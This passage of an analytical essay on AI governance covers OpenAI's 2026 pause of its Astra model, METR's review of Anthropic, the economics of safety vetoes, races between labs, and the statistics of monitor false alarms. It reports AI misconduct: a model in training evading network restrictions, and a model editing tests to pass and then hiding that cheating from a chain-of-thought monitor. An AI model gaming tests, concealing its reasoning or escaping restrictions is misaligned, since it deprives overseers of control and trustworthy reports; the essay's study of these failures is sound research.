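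| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Its safeguards needed to cover more of the training process | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | The new requirements for that run were in place | Restarted the run |
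| 1 September | Astra did meet the Critical threshold | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 20 September | A model in training had got around its network restrictions | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |

A rule that OpenAI had set in advance probably helped. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023, when no model came close to that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development because the framework required safeguards first. People agree more easily on such a rule when nobody yet has a product to delay, much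 as the savers in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model choose better before week 1.

OpenAI also restricted the work before it was sure. On 7 August it knew only that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, and it took more than three weeks to confirm them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, put off a downgrade to gather more support for it.

The rule can't be the whole explanation. The two-week training pause was also a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had no part. The September halt followed a security failure in which a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. In both cases leaders had new reasons to stop and seem to have wanted to. Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*,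 Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argues that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

Leaders who want to stop also need a way to do so. OpenAI had more control than a bank supervisor has over a bank because it owned the training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes staff checking workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November, OpenAI had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research run's further output within 35 seconds of a command, even if the project has no off switch of its own.

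OpenAI admits that the pause caused great cost and delays, and estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause was therefore more than symbolic, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after the first two weeks.

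It is much less clear that a safety team made the difference. TNW relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for each type of risk report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different risks. TNW notes that this could put the analysis closer to the engineers who can act on it, since warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But those senior staff also work in the teams that build the product.

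OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended a pause and Altman agreed, the group had influence, but the episode doesn't show what would have happened if he had disagreed. Executives were reluctant to give Superalignment what it needed, whereas in August they and the safety staff wanted the same thing, as far as outsiders can tell.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

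Anthropic took a different view that month, arguing in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Part of this argument depends on how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, because faster progress leaves less time to fix safeguards.

Anthropic invited METR to examine this. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data, interviewed staff, and compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

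METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on one index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no significant bottleneck that would prevent more. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

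METR was in a good position to notice a problem, because it had access that outsiders rarely get and Anthropic left it free to reach its own conclusions. It also had less to lose than the Gujarat auditors, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations. But AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company that dislikes its findings could stop inviting it.

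METR could give its views, but it couldn't make Anthropic slow down or correct the August report, and Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence other people could see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious, but it also means that the public is least likely to see the findings most relevant to the danger.

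Even so, METR may have had some effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. McCandlish had already promised an update on the policy, so Anthropic might have announced this anyway.

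OpenAI has begun a similar experiment, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, describes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. None of this gives the evaluators a veto either, though the limit on redactions makes their findings harder to suppress.

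### The case for leaving the last word with executives

There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's rule against filibusters. A safety team sees the dangers of a release but may know little about its benefits. Astra, for example, could help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, so delaying it is also risky. The person who weighs the dangers against the benefits should arguably be someone who answers to the board, the shareholders and the courts for the result. A committee with a veto could block one product after another without answering for what the company and its customers lost.

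The argument about weighing works only if the executive stands to lose from the harm. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in two months is worth $300 million to the company but carries a 2 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $400 million, so waiting is better overall. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $40 million, and an executive who considers only the company's finances will release the model. With these numbers, the executive has a financial reason to wait only if the company would bear more than three-quarters of the damage.

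A safety team can make the opposite mistake. If the chance of damage were 0.1 per cent, the expected damage would be $20 million and the early release would be worth it. A team that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for products might still oppose the release. Executives and safety staff both have motives that distort their judgment, which is a reason not to give either group unchecked final say.

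Accountability also requires more than one person in charge: someone has to find out about a bad decision and be able to act on it. If executives overrule a warning and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never hear of it. If the result is a disaster too large for any company to pay for, a penalty comes too late. Holding executives accountable is therefore more useful for moderate, repeated risks than for rare catastrophes.

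A company could keep most of the benefits of executive judgment while letting its safety team block a release until the board, not the chief executive, votes to proceed. Directors would still weigh the benefits of the release, and the team couldn't stop a product forever, but executives would have to make their case to people who can dismiss them. Anthropic already does something like this when its justification depends on marginal risk. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but under the framework executives can act without waiting for the board.

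Executives' power to overrule a safety team matters more when the two often disagree. If executives always take the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the group has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority (effective control over decisions) without formal authority (the right to make them). Outsiders could judge whether the power to overrule is a formality if OpenAI published how many recommendations its leadership had rejected, and why.

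### Routes past a blocked team

A safety team that executives have overruled can appeal to the board. OpenAI's board has the formal authority to reverse decisions, and in October 2025 the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its safety committee could halt releases. But using that authority against a chief executive is hard. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute wasn't about a particular model release, but directors will remember it when they consider overruling a popular chief executive.

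Regulators can act faster than boards when they have the power and want to use it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its index. The order shows that a government can intervene quickly, but the department used export controls and cited national security, so it isn't evidence that a government would respond to a worried employee. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies on publication and fines. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of a major release, and the act doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing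 a model.

Both routes depend on someone telling the board or the regulator, and an employee who does so can lose their job. The Californian act forbids companies to retaliate against certain employees who report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

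These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds the same evidence may have to rely on more general laws. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a reckless release may be legal. The act also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The European Union scheduled its whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, which helps only when a company breaks that act.

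Company policies can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and now allows informal questions about possible violations, which might suit someone who isn't sure enough to make an accusation. But a company with a good policy can still discourage staff from speaking out. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written policy as reasonable but finds that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign similar agreements and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

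Protection from retaliation makes it safer for employees to speak up, but it doesn't give them control over what the company does. A report to California's attorney general might lead to an investigation and a fine months later. If a model is due out next week, an employee would do better to convince a director or senior engineer who can stop the release.

### Races between companies

Even a chief executive who agrees with the safety team may feel unable to stop, because the danger may come from any of several companies and the executive controls only one. If a company pauses for a year and its rivals don't, it may lose customers and staff without making the world much safer.

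The companies have written this worry into their policies. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's marginal risk argument has a similar basis. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally.

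In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR, which was examining Anthropic at the time, found that the company's progress was accelerating. An executive could sincerely prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still prefer racing to slowing down alone, so the apparent hypocrisy may not be real.

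A simple game shows when an agreement would help. Two companies each choose whether to pause, and the numbers show how good the result is for your company:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You pause | 4 | 1 |
| You continue | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so pausing is better if q is above one half. In this version each company wants to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause, so shared standards and a way to check them could be enough. Trust gets harder with more companies. If a pause works only when every rival joins, and each independently does so with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them join is 0.51 with three rivals and 0.41 with four, so continuing becomes the better choice once there is a fourth rival.

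If a company that continues alone could win the whole market, the 3 becomes a 5. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3q, which is always 1 more than pausing. Trust no longer helps, and only a penalty larger than 1 would make a company pause. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be larger than 2.

Leaders would sound much the same in either game. The index points out that every company's call for a pause depends on the others stopping at the same time, under the same verifiable terms. An executive in the first game means this as an offer, but one in the second could say the same thing knowing that the conditions will probably never be met.

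The companies' actions suggest that they have some room to act alone. OpenAI paused work in August and September without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, and has since used that decision to argue that careful companies need common rules. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said that no security incident had prompted this. But a company can survive a delay of a few weeks more easily than one of a year.

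At the end of November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that all developers would share. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and revise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, so the proposal fits the first game better than the second.

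It also needs a measure that everyone can check. OpenAI prefers to combine perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company that suspected a rival of cheating would have trouble proving it.

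Antitrust law complicates any such agreement, because competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel restricting its output. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

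The two chief executives may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share test methods and incident reports with little legal risk, since this doesn't require anyone to produce less. A joint promise to stop training larger models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. A government could avoid this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with competitors. The law would also supply the penalty that the second game requires, at least within one country. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards partly because a national law can't stop a developer abroad.

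## The costs of tying detection to action

A safety team with a veto, or a government that can halt a training run, will sometimes stop harmless work. How often this happens depends largely on how rare real faults are. When they are very rare, almost all the alarms from even an accurate monitor are false.

### Why most flags on rare faults are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an AI agent's runs is bad, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of bad runs and 1 per cent of good ones. In a million runs:

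- 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are good, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about one in 106. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each flag, finding one bad run takes about 27 hours on average. Someone who has just closed a hundred false alarms may well close the next flag without reading it properly.

The same monitor would be far more trustworthy if faults were common. If 1 run in 10 were bad, 91 per cent of its flags would be right. Published accuracy figures can mislead for this reason. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes a monitor that caught 95 per cent of the cases of two kinds of cheating during a training run at OpenAI, with at least 77 per cent of its flags correct. But the model had found ways to cheat that worked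 in nearly all of its training tasks. If cheating were rare, a much larger share of the monitor's flags would be false.

Adding a second monitor can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it is just as accurate as the first and checks every flagged run, and staff respond only when both monitors flag a run. If the two make their errors independently, the second monitor also flags about 90 of the 95 bad runs but only 100 of the 9,999 good ones, so about 47 per cent of the runs flagged by both are bad. However, staff now fail to respond to about 10 bad runs in 100 instead of 5.

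AI monitors tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as models' mistakes become more alike.

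If each monitor flags a share *f* of good runs, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), the chance that both flag a good run is

f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

The table applies this formula to the million runs, with the equivalent formula for bad runs. The three middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI judges chose the better of two answers.

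| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Good runs flagged twice | Bad runs flagged twice | Double flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Independent errors | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open one | 793 | 91 | 10% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from small open models | 2,179 | 91 | 4% |
| 0.56 | Leading models from three companies | 5,643 | 93 | 1.6% |
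| 1 | Identical errors | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |

Even a modest correlation makes a second monitor much less effective at screening out false alarms. An independent second monitor repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms, but at a correlation of 0.21 it repeats about 22 in 100. Choosing between answers differs from watching agents, so real monitors may do better or worse than these rows suggest.

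Adding judges doesn't help much either. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten small judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Pairing a leading model with a small one reduces shared errors, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the table, which assumes equal accuracy, overstates how well that pair would perform. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to make the same errors, so a different design doesn't guarantee independence. Developers can find out how independent two monitors are only by running both on cases with known answers.

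### When a flag justifies stopping

A flag that is probably false can still be a good reason to stop. Let

- p be the probability that the fault is real,
- L be the loss that stopping would avert if it is real, and
- C be the cost of stopping.

Stopping costs C whether or not the fault is real. Carrying on costs nothing after a false alarm and L after a true one, so on average it costs p × L. Stopping is therefore better when

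p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

If stopping costs $10,000 and a real fault would do $2 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 0.5 per cent. A single flag from the monitor above, which has a 0.94 per cent chance of being right, is enough. If the damage would be only $200,000, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. Two independent flags would then justify stopping, but a single flag would not, and neither would two flags from monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.21.

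This rule gives the right answer only if whoever applies it counts all the costs. A detector who bears a share *a* of the cost of stopping and a share *b* of the loss will stop when

p > (a ÷ b) × (C ÷ L)

With the $10,000 stop and the $2 million loss, three people would behave quite differently:

| Who decides | Share of the cost of stopping | Share of the loss | Stops when the probability exceeds |
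| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who counts everything | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| A manager with a deadline | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| A safety officer whom others blame for accidents | 1% | 100% | 0.005% |

The manager ignores single flags even when they justify a stop. The safety officer's threshold is below 0.01 per cent, the share of all runs that are bad, so this officer would want to stop any run before a monitor had checked it. An officer who took all the blame for missed faults and none for delays would have a threshold of zero and would stop a run at any suspicion.

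The formula also suggests a fairly modest fix, because only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the threshold. A detector who bears 1 per cent of both costs has the same threshold as one who bears them in full. So a company doesn't have to make its responders pay for a disaster, as long as an unnecessary stop and a missed fault count against them in proportion to what each costs.

### Choosing not to know

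So far, the detector has already looked. A duty to act on what one finds can also discourage looking.

In an experiment Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007, people chose how to divide money with a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave each $5. When choosers could see all the payments, 26 per cent took A.

Other choosers saw only their own payments. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the ones above or the same two amounts swapped, in which case A was better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out which, for free. According to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, 56 per cent clicked. When A was worse for the stranger, 63 per cent of choosers still took it, including everyone who hadn't clicked and a quarter of those who had.

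*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) removed the effort of clicking as a possible reason for not looking by having 54 students, half of them choosers, open one of two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. The experimenters also couldn't tell who had chosen what. Selfish choices still rose from 22 to 78 per cent. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* (Robbett, Walsh and Matthews, 2024) studied 1,698 American party supporters and found that selfish choices rose from 28 to 49 per cent when people didn't know their partner's party. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that generous choices fell by an average of 15.6 percentage points and that 40 per cent of people avoided the information.

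The effect is well established, but the usual explanation, that people want an excuse to be selfish, accounts for only part of it. Anyone who doesn't look, for whatever reason, knows only that A pays them $1 more, so they have little reason to choose B. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), 878 people made several such decisions. 23 per cent didn't look when the choice was between their own money and a charity's, and 20 per cent didn't look when they were dividing money between two charities and had nothing to gain. Only about a fifth of those who avoided the information when their own money was at stake behaved throughout as if they wanted an excuse. A third avoided it in every situation, which looks more like inattention.

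Excuses may also matter less to people who see little wrong with the act. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* points out that someone who doesn't regard taking a bribe as a serious offence has less need for an excuse.

AI models sometimes decline to look too, though apparently for different reasons. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to launch a product, with the option of inspecting safety evidence first. In one set of 50 scenarios, all four always inspected when inspection was free and created no duties. Charging 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, cut inspection rates to between 18 and 72 per cent. A duty to fix whatever they found had little effect on most of the models unless it came with a threat of delay or cancellation. When inspection was free, o3 inspected only 40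 per cent of the time under both the duty and the threat, compared with 86 per cent under the duty alone.

The models also responded strongly to how bad a fault would be but only weakly to how likely it was. In the larger set of scenarios, raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 per cent increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The stopping rule gives probability and loss equal weight, so a sevenfold rise in either should have the same effect.

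### Rules that a company can avoid by not looking

When a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, that discovery costs the company money. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a thorough test would show its model to be over the threshold, and that the safeguards would then cause a delay costing $100 million. The thorough test has an expected cost of $20 million, excluding the cost of the testing itself. A weak test that would miss the problem half the time has an expected cost of $10 million. A company that considers only its own costs would prefer the weak test to the thorough one, and would most prefer not to test at all.

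Economists have studied the same difficulty with ordinary products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that companies learn less about their products' risks when they must publish what they learn. Suppose a company thinks its product is equally likely to be safe or risky. It would earn 10 if customers knew the product was safe, 2 if they knew it was risky, and 5 if they knew nobody had tested it.

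If the company must publish its results, it earns 10 or 2 after testing, an average of 6, which is 1 more than it earns without testing. If it may withhold them, customers will suspect that silence hides bad news, so a silent company earns perhaps 4. Testing then brings in 10 or 4, an average of 7, which is 3 more than staying silent without a test. So a test that costs 2 is worth buying only if the company may hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and more good news but leaves customers unaware of some dangers.

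Regulators could solve this problem by dictating the testing, but they often don't know enough to do it well. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Another solution is to make a company pay for all the harm it causes, whatever it knew, so that it saves nothing by staying ignorant. This fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) looks for rules that work even when liability is capped and regulators can impose penalties only after damage occurs. Under the payment schemes it analyses, the companies with most reason to expect damage gather the most evidence before launching.

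A simpler change is to treat an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold. In the example, the company would then be certain to face the $100 million delay if it didn't test. Testing would cut the chance of a delay to 20 per cent, saving the company $80 million on average. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. The rule still needs to define an adequate test, or companies will use weak tests that their models can pass.

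The experiments with people support the same conclusion, since inattentive people need a prompt more than a threat. Vu suggests making the ethical option the default and using less moral language, because moral language can make people feel threatened and so less willing to look. Researchers haven't tested the second suggestion much. If a test runs automatically before every release, nobody has to decide to look.

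### Correcting too far

People who look for a bias and want to correct it can overcorrect, because they usually have to guess how large it is, as Ms. Green does in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*.

Correcting for a bias makes a judgment less accurate if the correction is more than twice the size of the bias. If prejudice took one point off Mr. Jones's score, Ms. Green makes the score more accurate by adding less than two points. If she adds four, the score goes from one point too low to three points too high.

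She also may not know which of her judgments need correcting. If bias took two points off one of her five scores and she can't tell which, adding two points to all of them corrects one score but makes the other four wrong, much as a monitor's false alarms outnumber its true ones. A firm that requires partners to "correct for bias" could easily make this worse, because it strengthens their motive to adjust scores without telling them which ones or by how much. Having another partner score the candidates from scratch avoids the guesswork, although two partners may share a prejudice just as two monitors share errors.

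### Penalising a model for what it writes

OpenAI tried penalising a model in training when it wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. Baker and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

Researchers trained a model to fix software, rewarding it when the software passed a set of tests. The model could edit the tests, though its instructions forbade this. Without any penalty, it learned to cheat openly, and a monitor that read only its reasoning eventually caught nearly all of the cheating. The researchers then trained another copy that earned the reward only if it passed the tests and didn't set off the monitor. This copy cheated less and produced more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The copy's reasoning looked like ordinary debugging, even when it went on to change a test so that the test would pass.

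A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the training rewards both. In the earlier example, a trick works half the time and honest work succeeds a tenth of the time. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of the tricks that the model plans in writing, these tricks earn 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 on average, compared with 0.1 for honest work. A trick with no written plan still earns up to 0.5, so training favours it even if the model has no wish to deceive.

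Early in training, the penalty only helped. It caused problems later, and a developer would struggle to notice when they began. Suppose cheating falls from 400 runs in 1,000 to 200, while the share the monitor catches falls from 95 to 2 per cent. The number of flagged runs then drops from 380 to 4. Anyone counting flags would conclude that cheating had almost vanished, when half of it remained.

The experiment made concealment easy, because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions and the cheating was simple. A complicated trick may be hard to carry out without written reasoning. If the trick in the example worked less than a tenth of the time without a written plan, honest work would earn more reward on average. But Baker and colleagues expect more capable models to need less written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against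 putting strong pressure on that reasoning.

Developers can instead use the flags to find and fix the task that the model exploited. In the larger training run at OpenAI, the model had learned to end a program before all the tests ran, and to make the software skip them. Staff fixed the bugs that allowed this, and both kinds of cheating quickly became less common. Such a fix removes the reward for the trick whether or not the model writes about it, so the model has much less reason to hide its plans.

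Repairing the faults that a monitor reveals doesn't entirely remove the pressure on a model to hide its tricks. If developers repair only those faults, training will keep rewarding the tricks that the model performs without mentioning them. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect, but they considered it possible. Also looking for faults in another way, such as having people inspect a random sample of unflagged runs, would reduce the risk.

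### Making action cheaper and reports safer

Pausing a run costs less than ending it, so a pause needs less evidence. If a short pause costs $500, a single flag justifies one when a real fault would do more than about $53,000 of damage. If ending the run costs $10,000, the same flag justifies it only when a real fault would do more than $1 million of damage. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts uses this difference. Pausing loses its advantage if nobody investigates during the pause, or if stopping halfway is harmful, as it might be when an agent is moving a hospital's records between computers.

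A company can pause a run at the first flag and end it only if an independent reviewer agrees. This gives the reviewer time to check and prevents most needless endings. Where possible, the reviewer should see different evidence from the first check, such as the agent's actions instead of its reasoning. The reviewer also shouldn't be the manager with the deadline or the officer who takes the blame for every accident.

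Protection for people who report faults has to cover honest mistakes. If one warning in 106 is right, a company that protects only people whose warnings are right leaves the other 105 unprotected. Protection should depend on what the person knew when they spoke up. Covering honest mistakes will bring in more false alarms, and the company has to pay for enough staff to check the reports, or they will pile up unread.

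Rewards for finding faults address motive more directly. They work best when they are separate from the rewards for finishing the work, as in OpenAI's training of models to confess. Paying for every report would produce a flood of them, but a company can combine a reward *r* for a confirmed fault with a charge *f* for a false alarm. Someone who cares only about the money then reports when

p × r > (1 − p) × f

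To make people report whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 0.5 per cent, the reward has to be 199 times the charge, for example a $1,990 reward and a $10 charge. The half hour it takes to write a careful report could replace the monetary charge. A much higher charge would discourage people with worthwhile doubts from reporting them.

A reward for confirmed faults can also tempt people to create them. Baker and colleagues recall that in 1902 the government in Hanoi paid for rat tails to rid the city of rats, and people began farming them. A programmer who earns $1,990 for each bug found in their own code could similarly add bugs to find, and so could an AI model whose training rewards it for finding faults in its own work. The company can avoid this by paying for faults only when the finder had no part in making them.
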